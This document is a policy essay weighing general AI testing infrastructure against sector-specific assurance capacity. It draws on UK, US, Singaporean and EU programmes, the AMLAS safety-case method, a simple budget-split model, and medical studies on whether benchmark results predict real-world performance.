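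AISI offers much less on sector testing and legal powers. Its work still centres on leading models and the companies that build them. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes AISI's change of name in February 2025 as a shift from reliable and ethical AI towards security threats and crime, with a new team for criminal misuse. That work matters, but it is further from testing a triage product alongside a health regulator. AISI cannot supply the legal powers, which only Parliament can grant.

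However, AISI never offered what Ada found missing. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* notes that AISI's evaluations do not aim to certify any system as safe. Ada's criticism therefore applies mainly to a government that funds AISI but leaves the rest of the assurance undone. It may also apply less outside the UK. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls AISI the only well-resourced institute of its kind. A country without such an institute could agree with everything Ada says about context and still want to fund general testing next.

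Ada's 2026 briefing, *Measuring up*, is about whether AI makes the public sector more productive, so it supports the sector case only by analogy. Markson (2026) reported in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* that the briefing found most studies measure time or money saved and ignore effects on service quality. The briefing also argued that gains depend heavily on the setting. Imogen Parker (2026), an associate director at Ada, explains in an article also called *Measuring up* that the same tool could save time in one organisation and create work in another, and that researchers rarely follow up pilots. If a tool's benefits vary this much between workplaces, its harms probably do too, although the briefing was not designed to show that.

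The briefing's standards would also be useful for checking the sector case. Ada wants studies to give ranges and count costs over a technology's whole life, but its own £100 million figure for regulation has no range and leaves out whole-life costs.

### How a team builds a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out a method for building a safety case for a component that learned its behaviour from data. They developed the method at the University of York for fields such as healthcare, driving and manufacturing.

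*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete worked example of the six-stage AMLAS process. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and stops the car, and it runs in an industry-grade simulator.

1. The team defines the setting. It describes the whole system, the conditions in which it will operate, and the hazards to which the learned component could contribute. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car 50 metres from a crossing, which must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. For cancer screening, the team would record which X-ray machines supply the images and whether a clinician independently checks the result.

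2. The team derives requirements that it can measure. Software that finds pedestrians draws a box around each one, so the requirement might be that no box is more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. In cancer screening, the team would set acceptable rates of correct and false alarms, taking account of how well human experts do.

3. The team justifies its data. It specifies what the data must cover and then assembles separate sets for training, for checks during development and for final verification. SMIRK's images came from the simulator, and Borg and colleagues found that this particularly limited the validity of the negative examples, which teach the software what is not a pedestrian.

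4. The team trains the model and selects a version. Borg and colleagues warn that the formula for ranking versions contains important trade-offs. A formula could, for instance, favour a version that brakes for shadows over one that misses a child, and the team has to agree on that choice.

5. The team tests the model on the verification data, which must not have influenced the training in any way.

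6. The team puts the model into the full system and tests that system in the conditions it defined at the start. Borg and colleagues tested the braking as well as the detection, because many safety violations do not show up in tests of the model alone. SMIRK also checks while running for images unlike those it was trained on. Monitoring has to continue after launch, since roads, patients and software all change.

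Each stage ends with a written argument that connects the evidence to a claim about safety. If the evidence does not support the claim, the team may have to go back and change the data, the model or the requirements. Some stages could reuse more from general infrastructure than others.

| Stage | Reuse of general tools | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Define the setting | Little | People who know the road or the clinic have to describe it |
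| Derive requirements | Little | Someone with authority in the sector has to decide what risk is acceptable |
| Justify the data | Some | Software can find gaps and duplicates but cannot supply patients or pedestrians |
| Train and select | Much | The learning software is general; the weight of each error is a sector judgement |
| Test the model | Much | A tool such as Inspect can run and score the cases |
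| Deploy and monitor | Some | Software can raise alerts; staff have to test the whole system and respond |

The ratings are rough, but they fit the bottleneck argument fairly well. General tools help most in the middle of the process, and a team that has never defined its setting or its acceptable risk has no inputs for them. Hawkins and colleagues make this dependence explicit in AMLAS, which takes as an input the safety requirements for the whole system, which domain experts or regulators are supposed to provide.

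Assurance also takes a lot of work even when the problem is small. Borg and colleagues deliberately chose a minimal set of driving conditions and still produced a large safety case, with 34 pieces of documented evidence. The paper has ten authors from six organisations. They released the system and the safety case under an open licence, so the next team working on emergency braking can build on both.

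AMLAS raises two difficulties for the sector-first position. First, the method is itself a shared general tool, which York wrote once and which both a car maker and a hospital can use. Second, evidence may be specific to a single site rather than a whole sector. Hawkins and colleagues cite models that predict deaths among Covid-19 patients in intensive care. These models are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission rules, which vary with demand and capacity. A national body could require checks for this sensitivity, but each hospital would have to carry them out.

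The method is also a poor fit for the newest products. AMLAS concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples before release, mainly those that classify things. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to software that learns by trial and error. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) considers driving models that also take user instructions, and finds existing approaches unsuitable because they do not address the hazards those instructions create. There may be the same gap in assurance for the hospital's language model, which takes free text from nurses. Researchers could close this gap separately for each sector, but much of the work would probably be the same for all of them.

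### Evidence from practitioners

The premise that sectors lack money and staff needs evidence from people who work in them. The UK government has sought this evidence since at least 2022. That year, its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation described interviews and a survey on barriers to assurance in recruitment, finance and automated vehicles in *From roadmap to reality*.

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent account. Imperial College London supported the study, and three of its four authors work at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers reviewed official guidance and held 15 interviews with government representatives and industry suppliers between August and October 2025.

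Their findings mostly support the bottleneck argument. They call the lack of in-house knowledge, personnel and infrastructure one of the most critical barriers to widespread use of AI in UK defence and security. Some organisations cannot test AI in realistic conditions, and much of the funding for autonomous systems will not arrive until 2027. Interviewees also said that assurance firms concentrate on frontier AI, while defence needs to assure a much wider range of systems. The authors warn that a national AI laboratory without a defence focus might test individual commercial models and miss the risks of connecting them to military systems.

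Defence and security organisations differ in how well they do AI assurance, so a grant to the sector as a whole could easily go to those that need it least. One interviewee said that national security organisations generally did assurance well because they had started early and hired the right people. Others described defence as having "pockets of excellence" but immature AI assurance. Many police organisations had barely begun. The police had outsourced tests of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company.

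Some of the shortages also have general remedies. Buyers could not tell good assurance firms from bad ones, partly because there was no certification, and a certification scheme could serve many sectors. Shared tools can also start in a single organisation. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, built software called Bailo to keep records of AI models and their reviews, then released it for anyone to use. Fifteen interviews are enough to identify problems of this kind but not to measure them, and people who work in an underfunded field are likely to say that it needs money.

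techUK compared five sectors in *A Maturing AI Assurance Ecosystem* (2025), using discussions at events it held in June 2025. Finance was comparatively advanced because banks have long had to validate the models they use for lending and risk. Health had advanced clinical innovation but inconsistent digital systems across hospitals. Schools lacked consistent capacity to check suppliers' claims, in a sector with more than nine million learners. Health and defence had more money for AI pilots than education and justice did.

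The comparison suggests that the bottleneck is tighter in schools than in banks, which is a reason to fund particular sectors rather than all of them. But techUK also reports substantial expertise within sectors that is not specific to any one of them. It asks for formal ways to share lessons between sectors, and wants organisations to build on established assurance practices rather than create new ones.

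techUK has an interest in that advice. It represents around 1,000 technology companies, and through the consortium's Industry Advisory Group it speaks for firms that build assurance tools as well as for buyers of AI. Its members would gain from fewer new requirements and from more public spending on assurance. Its account of how sectors differ is probably more reliable than its recommendations, since members have less to gain from saying that schools are worse prepared than banks.

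### Duplication and capture

If each sector gets its own programme, several may pay for the same work. Karner and colleagues found duplication even within a single sector, where poor communication between government bodies left organisations unaware of what their peers had already done. Supporters of sector funding can reply that sectors would duplicate only software and methods, since data such as patient records and accident reports are specific to each sector. For software and methods, Karner and colleagues suggest a central hub that tells organisations what assurance they need and who can provide it. This reply is reasonable, but it means spending some of the money on shared infrastructure.

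A harder problem is capture, in which established companies shape public rules or spending to suit themselves. Police organisations cannot describe sensitive operations to the whole market, so they tend to return to the same few vetted suppliers. Small firms may be unable to bear the risk of a defence contract. If the vetted suppliers also help to design a publicly funded test, the test may fit their products and keep newcomers out.

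General testing has the same weakness. AISI depends on a few developers for early access, and evaluators told Ada that current practice served companies' interests better than the public's. Ada's preferred model is medicine, where drug companies help develop the measures used in clinical trials but the regulator decides whether a product goes on sale. This only works if the regulator has enough expertise to overrule the companies, and the sector-first argument rests on the premise that many regulators don't. If that is right, a sector's first funding would be safer spent on the regulator's own technical team than on grants to the suppliers it will have to judge.

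## The case for funding both, and what would decide the split

A regulator that hired its own technical team would still need testing software, and the cheapest choice would often be software that other regulators already use. For this reason, supporters of funding both argue that shared tools and sector specialists make each other more useful, so a government that pays for only one wastes part of its money. Few people in the debate would deny this outright. How to divide the budget is much harder to settle, and official plans that recommend both tend to leave it open.

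### NTIA's report and its commenters

In April 2023, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold companies accountable for the AI they build and use. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) gives NTIA's conclusions from more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 of them from individuals and 175 from organisations.

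NTIA recommended that each sector have its own accountability measures, supported by government expertise that serves every sector. It accepted much of the sector-first case, because spotting AI risks in health, education, employment, finance or transport often takes knowledge of that field. But some risks cross sectors, either because they lie in a general-purpose model or because someone uses a specialised product in a setting its developer never intended. NTIA also thought some sector regulators lacked the expertise to define and apply their own measures. A central body could give them technical and legal help.

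That body might also keep national registers of high-risk AI uses and of audits, run a database of AI incidents, help set standards for auditors, and review some high-risk products before release. The incident database is probably the best of these to share, since a hospital could learn of a fault reported by a bank that uses the same model.

NTIA called the combination "baseline plus", a phrase it took from a commenter. Every model and application would meet a common baseline of assurance, and riskier ones would have to do more. For the hospital's triage tool, the baseline might cover resistance to manipulation and consistency between runs, and the health regulator might add a test on sepsis. This is a sensible way to divide duties, but it doesn't settle how to split the budget, because either the baseline or the additions could be more expensive.

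The funding needs Goodman lists are test datasets, computing power, tools that give evaluators access to models, support for red teaming, training, and federal staff who can run and review evaluations. Goodman does not give their costs or rank them. NTIA proposed both supporting independent auditors and building the government's own testing capacity, but left policymakers to decide the order of these proposals, which it called an urgent question. It judged the market for AI audits too immature for the government to require audits of every high-risk product, but said a requirement would make the market grow faster. Audit requirements might therefore produce some of the assurance that now seems to need grants.

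The commenters disagreed about which bodies should hold the shared expertise. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, wanted the country to rely on existing sector regulators and equip them for AI. Google DeepMind proposed that sector regulators oversee the use of AI, with guidance from a central agency such as NIST. Researchers at Boston University and the University of Chicago wanted a new agency that would write baseline safety rules and lend its experts to other agencies. Microsoft endorsed a new regulator to license foundation models. The accountancy firm Ernst and Young doubted that uniform requirements would be practical even within one sector.

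MITRE's proposal would put most of the money into sectors, whereas a new central agency would need a permanent budget. So people can agree that both levels matter and still want very different spending. Organisations also disagreed about whether audits should be mandatory. The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, wanted them to be, while OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce favoured voluntary commitments.

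Nextgov's *NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability* (2024) lists sector-specific oversight and funding for the field among the points on which NTIA found significant agreement. Some of this support came from industry. SIIA (2023), a trade association for software and information companies, asked for government guidance and oversight of high-risk AI in each sector. Wide agreement among people who chose to comment suggests that the mix is politically feasible, but it is weak evidence that the mix works, because hardly anyone had tried it in 2023.

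In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that the United States should encourage businesses to hire more AI developers and engineers, not divert those resources to auditors and lawyers. She also says that voluntary frameworks adapt faster. Her objection applies to both general tools and sector capacity, and it has some force, because NTIA reported a shortage of people able to evaluate AI and many of them could be building it instead. It is less persuasive about emergency physicians, who would not otherwise be writing software. Assurance may also increase adoption if hospitals are holding back from buying AI because they cannot tell whether it works.

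### How NIST tests models on other people's data

NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), the testing programme it launched in July 2026, is a practical attempt to join general infrastructure to sector knowledge. Experts in a field supply the data and the task, and NIST supplies everything needed to run the test. If the programme grows as planned, the triage hospital could use it like this:

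1. The hospital submits a dataset that nobody else can see, such as several thousand triage cases without names, and a task, such as giving each case an urgency level.
2. NIST stores the data in a closed environment and sets up a test with a fixed metric.
3. Developers submit models, and NIST runs each of them on the hidden cases.
4. NIST publishes each model's score, with a measure of uncertainty, on a public leaderboard.

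The hospital learns how well leading models do on its own patients without running the test itself. Developers see how their models compare with rivals' on cases that no model could have seen in training. Publishing the cases through an open library would end their secrecy, so AITE meets a need that software such as Inspect does not.

NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tasks as quantum dot control, human genome variant curation, and public safety visual event recognition. NIST says all three test large vision language models, which process images as well as text. The genome task shows the model an image of a small region of the genome, and the public safety task concerns events in video.

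The quantum task involves quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons and that physicists adjust by changing voltages. The model sees part of a chart of the device's electrical response and gives the probabilities that it shows no dot, one dot or two. NIST compares these with experts' labels and reports the mean squared error, which is zero for a perfect model.

NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives an "Example Model 1" an error of 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.30. A reader from outside physics cannot tell whether that is good. Suppose that each label gives one state a probability of 1, and that NIST averages the squared error over the three probabilities. A model that ignored the chart and always answered one third for each state would then score (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) ÷ 3, or about 0.22. On those assumptions, the example model did slightly worse than that. NIST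 presumably included it to show how the test works. But even when a score is precise, someone from the field has to judge what would count as useful, and NIST's infrastructure does not supply that judgement.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* acknowledges the main limit, which is that results should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, though some generalisation may become possible once there are many datasets. A hospital in Ohio should therefore be cautious about a leaderboard based on patients in Boston. *AITE* also says that a result is not an endorsement of any product.

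AITE would also miss much of what the hospital needs to know. It tests only the model, not the finished product or how nurses use it. Participation is voluntary, so a supplier expecting a poor score can stay away. A sector regulator with the right powers could require a test before sale, but NIST cannot.

The programme is also still very small. NIST launched it with three tests and results from a single model, and will accept only a very limited number of additions in the current phase. It plans to reach hundreds of tests, but gives no dates for the later phases because they depend on capacity and on how many people take part. In the early phases, NIST will choose data providers partly by how easily it can integrate their tests. This is reasonable for a new programme, but it may favour tidy scientific images over emergency records full of abbreviations and missing values.

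Under AITE, NIST pays to run the tests, while the data provider pays for the cases, the permissions and the experts' labels. The same expert work can be used to test many models, so each hour of it is more useful. But the hours are no cheaper, and no easier for a busy hospital to spare. If no hospital can afford to prepare a dataset, NIST will have no medical triage test to run.

### What the United States asked for and what it got

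The Trump administration rescinded the executive order on which much of NTIA's report relied, and it is far more hostile to regulation. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) nevertheless recommends both general evaluation and sector testing. Its reasons differ from NTIA's, because the administration wants faster adoption. The plan names healthcare as a sector that is slow to adopt AI, partly because people distrust or misunderstand the technology and lack clear standards for managing its risks.

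The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed progress up to 27 August 2026. In March, NIST had reported on its share of the work.

| What the plan asked for | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Guidelines for federal agencies that test their own AI | NIST published draft guidance on automated evaluations |
| Better science of measuring AI models | CAISI evaluated general capabilities and built a system that searches for attacks on AI agents |
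| Testbeds in fields such as agriculture, transport and healthcare delivery | The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded testbeds in agriculture, transport, disaster response, wireless systems and other fields |
| Efforts by domain, for example in healthcare, energy and agriculture | NIST was designing pilots in manufacturing and cybersecurity, and planned roundtables on healthcare, finance and education |

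The general work had produced more that outsiders could inspect. CAISI, NIST's centre for testing advanced AI, had published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with the UK's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of a third, Kimi K3. The sector work had produced grants, meetings and plans for pilots. The difference could mean that general testing was the better investment, or that a central team can publish a report sooner than a hospital can set up a place to test AI safely.

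The Wilson Center favours something like the second explanation for the plan as a whole. It counts 7 of the 103 recommendations as complete (meaning that the government has published the required output), 54 as partly implemented, 9 as in progress and 33 as impossible to verify from public information. Departments made the most progress on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document, and less on those that depended on building something, money from Congress or cooperation between agencies. Sector capacity usually needs all three, so a government that judges its programmes by early output will tend to overrate general tools.

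The review also found no public evidence of how agencies use CAISI's findings when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure. It suggests that industry confusion about what benchmarks are good for may be the reason. Supporters of sector capacity would give a simpler explanation, that the agencies lack people who can use general results to make decisions. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right, and agencies may be using the findings without saying so.

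The plan gave healthcare, energy and agriculture as examples, but NIST's pilots were in manufacturing and cybersecurity, where it drew on existing connections with industry. Using those connections is probably the quickest way to get a pilot running, but it directs help to sectors that already have good contacts with a standards agency, and these may not be the ones with the worst shortages.

The plan's recommendations on evaluation name the agencies responsible but no sums. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan objects that the plan gives NSF the job of developing testbeds while the administration is "gutting" that agency. The Wilson Center found that NSF has since funded testbeds in several fields, which partly answers his objection but does not show that the testbeds are working or that their funding will last. The plan's emphasis on adoption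 may also limit the testbeds, because its domain efforts are meant to measure how much AI raises productivity. A productivity study would show whether a triage tool saves the hospital's nurses time, but might not count the sepsis cases the tool missed.

### Singapore, the European Union and Japan

Singapore took the opposite approach to AITE, starting with products in use and drawing general methods from them. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how the pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or other content) with 16 specialist testing firms.

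Like supporters of sector funding, the AI Verify Foundation thought that most testing focused on the safety of models and neglected the reliability of finished applications, which have more places to fail. It published the results of its pilot on 29 May 2025, less than four months after the launch. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the organisers found human experts essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This is evidence that shared software won't soon replace scarce specialists, although the pilot is more than a year old and automated testing has probably improved since.

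Most of the work that followed the pilot was general. IMDA used the pilot to help write a starter kit of voluntary guidelines for testing applications. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* says the kit initially covered four risks: invented information, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to attack. There were also plans to build the findings into the foundation's open-source testing toolkit. The kit would help the triage hospital check whether its tool invents symptoms or obeys instructions hidden in a referral letter, but not whether the tool misses sepsis or nurses trust it too much.

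The pilot therefore suggests funding a few trials in real workplaces first when nobody knows what a shared tool should do, since they may be a cheap way to find out. A sceptic could reply that specialists already knew about all four risks, so the trials may have changed the toolkit less than the organisers imply.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* measures the pilot by participation: more than 100 people, at least 33 companies and 10 industries. These figures don't show whether the tested products became safer. The 17 deployers averaged fewer than two per industry, which is too few to show what any one sector needs. Besides helping sectors, the pilot was meant to grow the market for outside assurance firms, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, a statement by the country's digital ministry. The government followed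 the pilot with a permanent version. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* reports that it opened in July 2025 and checks products against eleven principles mapped to international standards.

The European Union has put more of its money into physical sites. Since 2023, the European Commission and member states have shared the cost of Testing and Experimentation Facilities for healthcare, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities, where companies can try AI products in realistic conditions. The Commission budgeted 40 to 60 million euros for each over five years, or 8 to 12 million a year. The UK's £11 million fund would pay for one such facility for little more than a year. Japan's central AI Safety Institute instead convenes working groups on fields such as healthcare and robotics. These groups cost far less than test sites and can adapt general guidance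 to a sector, but they cannot provide places to test products, such as a hospital ward for trying out a robot.

### A simple model of the split

An illustration with invented numbers shows why people who favour both kinds of spending can still disagree about the shares. A government has 100 to spend on three equal sectors. General spending, G, reaches all three of them. The rest divides equally, so each sector receives

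s = (100 − G) ÷ 3

The best value of G depends on how general spending (G) and a sector's own spending (s) combine to produce assurance in that sector. Under an addition rule, assurance is G + s, so either kind can replace the other. Under a product rule, it is √(G × s), so each kind makes the other more productive and neither achieves anything alone. Under a bottleneck rule, it is the smaller of G and s, so raising only the larger one adds nothing.

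| G | s | Addition | Product | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 28.9 | 16.7 |
| 75 | 8.3 | 83.3 | 25 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Under the addition rule, the best split puts all 100 into general tools, because a pound spent there counts in three sectors instead of one. Under the product rule, general tools get 50, since G × (100 − G) is largest when the two parts are equal. Under the bottleneck rule, they get 25, where G equals s.

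The effect of adding sectors depends on the rule. With twelve sectors, general tools still get everything under the addition rule, and by a wider margin, as in the earlier example of building software once. They still get half under the product rule. Under the bottleneck rule they get only 100 ÷ 13, or about 8, because twelve sectors now need their own specialists.

If there are three sectors and the government has no idea which rule is true, an even split between general tools and sector-specific capacity (G = 50) is a reasonable choice. It achieves two thirds of the best possible result under addition, all of it under the product rule and two thirds under the bottleneck rule. No other split guarantees as much under all three. But this assumes that general tools work equally well in every sector and that the government is starting from nothing, neither of which is likely.

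Under the addition rule, a pound of general testing is worth as much to each sector as a pound of its own testing. If only a share t of general spending's value transfers to each sector, a sector's assurance becomes tG + s. With three equally funded sectors, moving one pound from the sectors to general tools adds t to each sector's assurance and subtracts a third of a pound. General spending is better only if t is greater than 1/3, or 1/n for n sectors. If t is 0.2 and the budget is 100, spending it all on general tools gives each sector 20, while dividing it among three sectors gives each 33.3. Dividing it among twelve gives each only 8.3, so general tools are then better even though they transfer poorly.

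General tools can produce more assurance on average while leaving some sectors with less. Suppose that t is 0.7 in finance and 0.2 in both medicine and transport. Spending 100 on general tools produces 70 + 20 + 20 = 110 units of assurance, against 100 if the sectors split the money equally, but medicine and transport each get 20 units instead of 33.3. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the lost assurance would have prevented, and a missed case of sepsis does more harm than most banking errors.

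The share of harm that crosses sector lines matters in a similar way. Suppose that a share c of all harm comes from faults in models that every sector uses, and that only general testing catches these. For the remaining harm, the addition rule with transfer still applies:

value to each sector = cG + (1 − c)(tG + s)

General spending is the better choice once c exceeds 25% if t is zero, or about 12% if t is 0.2. A fairly small amount of shared risk can therefore shift the choice from sector-specific to general spending, provided that general testing catches that risk and developers act on the findings.

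Existing spending may matter most in deciding how to split the next budget. Suppose a country already spends 40 on general tools and 5 in each of three sectors, and has 30 more to allocate. Under the bottleneck rule, giving it all to the sectors raises each from 5 to 15, and assurance rises to 15. Giving it all to general tools leaves assurance at 5. Putting a quarter of the new money into general tools, the right share when starting from nothing, raises assurance to 12.5. General tools would not become the limit until the sectors had received a total of 105 in new money.

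The split is nearly the same under the product rule, with 27.5 of the new 30 going to the sectors. Only the addition rule leaves out what the country already has. So when existing spending is very lopsided, people may agree on the next grant even if they disagree about how the two kinds of funding combine. By the same reasoning, a country with strong sector regulators and no central institute should favour general tools.

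The bottleneck rule fits the regulator example in the sector-first case while clinicians' hours are the limit. A shared tool that saves those hours moves the example towards the product rule. AITE has features of both, since it needs experts' data before it can test anything but then uses their work many times. The addition rule fits best where a general test, such as a check on whether a model gives consistent answers, can replace some local work. All three rules could apply in one country at once, for different risks.

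The model leaves out a good deal. It treats all sectors as equal in size and danger. Under the addition rule, returns never diminish, so the rule gives an all-or-nothing answer that no sensible government would follow exactly. The model sets no minimum scale, although a half-built test site is of little use. It also assumes that money turns into capacity at once, when a software team might start within months and a hospital might wait years for physicians who can evaluate AI. Finally, it omits legal powers, which money cannot buy, and tests that suppliers would have paid for anyway.

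Treating transfer as a fixed number may be the most misleading simplification. Hidden data from real hospitals could make a general test much better at predicting performance in medicine, and that data comes from sector spending. Take three sectors and a budget of 100 under the addition rule, with t at 0.2. All-general spending gives each sector 20, and all-sector spending gives each 33.3. Suppose instead that spending 30 in the sectors also produces test data that raise t to 0.5. If the other 70 goes to general tools, each sector gets 0.5 × 70 + 10 = 45, which is more than either extreme gives.

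## Whether general test results predict performance in a sector

In the simple model of the budget split, transfer was a single number, t. Experiments suggest that transfer varies from task to task and depends heavily on who is using the AI.

### What a test measures, and where its result holds

A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers claim it measures, and external validity if its results hold outside the test, for other people, places and times. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, a review, contrasts medical exams with treating patients. Exam questions require a model to recall guidelines about a neatly described patient, whereas managing diabetes means adjusting drugs over a long period as blood sugar and other illnesses change. An exam score could therefore measure medical knowledge well but skill at treating diabetes poorly.

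How closely general test results must predict performance in a sector depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between two models only needs a general test to rank them correctly. A regulator deciding whether a product is safe enough needs the score to predict how safe it will be in the clinic, because even the best of five models may be dangerous.

A well-known case of test results failing to carry over to a new setting predates today's language models. Epic, which makes patient record software, supplied many US hospitals with a model that warned staff of sepsis. The company had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the probability that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*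 (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an area of 0.63. At the alert setting the paper examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and 88% of the stays it flagged involved no sepsis.

Epic has since released a second version that hospitals can train on their own records, largely accepting the point about local data. The original was a conventional statistical model with a fixed list of inputs. A language model trained on far more varied material might perform better in new settings, so the Michigan result is a reason to check a developer's figures but not a reliable estimate of how inaccurate they will be today.

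### When members of the public use the model

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own score predicts how well people do with its help in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website. Each group produced 600 responses.

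| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming relevant conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times higher. If a third of the people using models named a relevant condition, that ratio would mean about 47% of the control group did.

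The transcripts show two points where users failed to benefit from the models' knowledge. First, users often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Second, users did only slightly better than random selection when choosing among the models' suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions that users finally listed.

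Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They first tested the models on 236 questions that matched the scenarios' conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' accuracy was largely uncorrelated with how well participants did, and models sometimes scored above 80% where participants scored below 20%. The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and their scores on conditions were unrelated to real people's scores on the same scenarios.

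This is strong evidence that a regulator cannot use an exam score to predict how well the public will do with a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about choosing between models. The study compared results across scenarios, so it shows that a model's exam score on a topic doesn't predict which cases its users will get wrong. Three models are too few to judge with much confidence whether a model with better exam scores generally helps its users more. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully or less.

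### When clinicians use it

Users with medical training can do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. Medical students probably know which findings to enter and can recognise a good suggestion, the two steps where Bean's participants failed.

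Trials with qualified doctors have given mixed results. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* surveys them briefly. It cites one study in which a model made physicians' diagnoses more accurate, and another in which physicians with a model did no better than those with conventional resources, although the model alone outperformed them.

In Kenya, results on test cases can be compared with real care, which is rarely possible. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* used written cases from Kenyan primary care. It and similar work from Rwanda concluded that leading models can generalise effectively to front-line African healthcare. In the Rwandan study, the models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points above local clinicians on a five-point scale, and lost only 0.2 to 0.3 points when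 the cases were in Kinyarwanda. Both tests were local, so they ought to predict local performance better than an American exam would.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested a language model with real patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. Staff with a three-year clinical diploma treated most of the patients. The researchers randomly assigned 52 staff to use a tool that read their notes and offered advice, while 51 worked without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and staff, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

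The tool did improve the written record. Expert reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan as satisfactory when staff had used it, with odds about 1.7 times higher for each. So the models' advantage on written cases carried over to notes and plans, but the trial could not show that it improved patients' outcomes. One reason may be that about 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, which left little room for better diagnoses to improve outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

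*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a dilemma in designing trials. Deaths matter most to patients but have many causes besides the AI, and measures that are easy to attribute to the AI, such as the quality of a note, matter less. A government that funds trials in real care should therefore expect some inconclusive results.

### What current medical benchmarks predict

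Newer medical benchmarks try to close the gap by staying nearer to real work. General software can help, as *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) showed by adapting the HELM test package to medical tasks. OpenAI has followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, which, according to *MDIA* (2026), contains 525 cases selected from 15,079 conversations that clinicians had with a chatbot. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, checked the benchmark's 985 clinical marking criteria against medical guidelines. It found that the guidelines supported about 89% of the criteria and contradicted 28 of them. The benchmark therefore seems to be a fair test of whether a model follows guidelines, but this does not show whether patients do better when it does.

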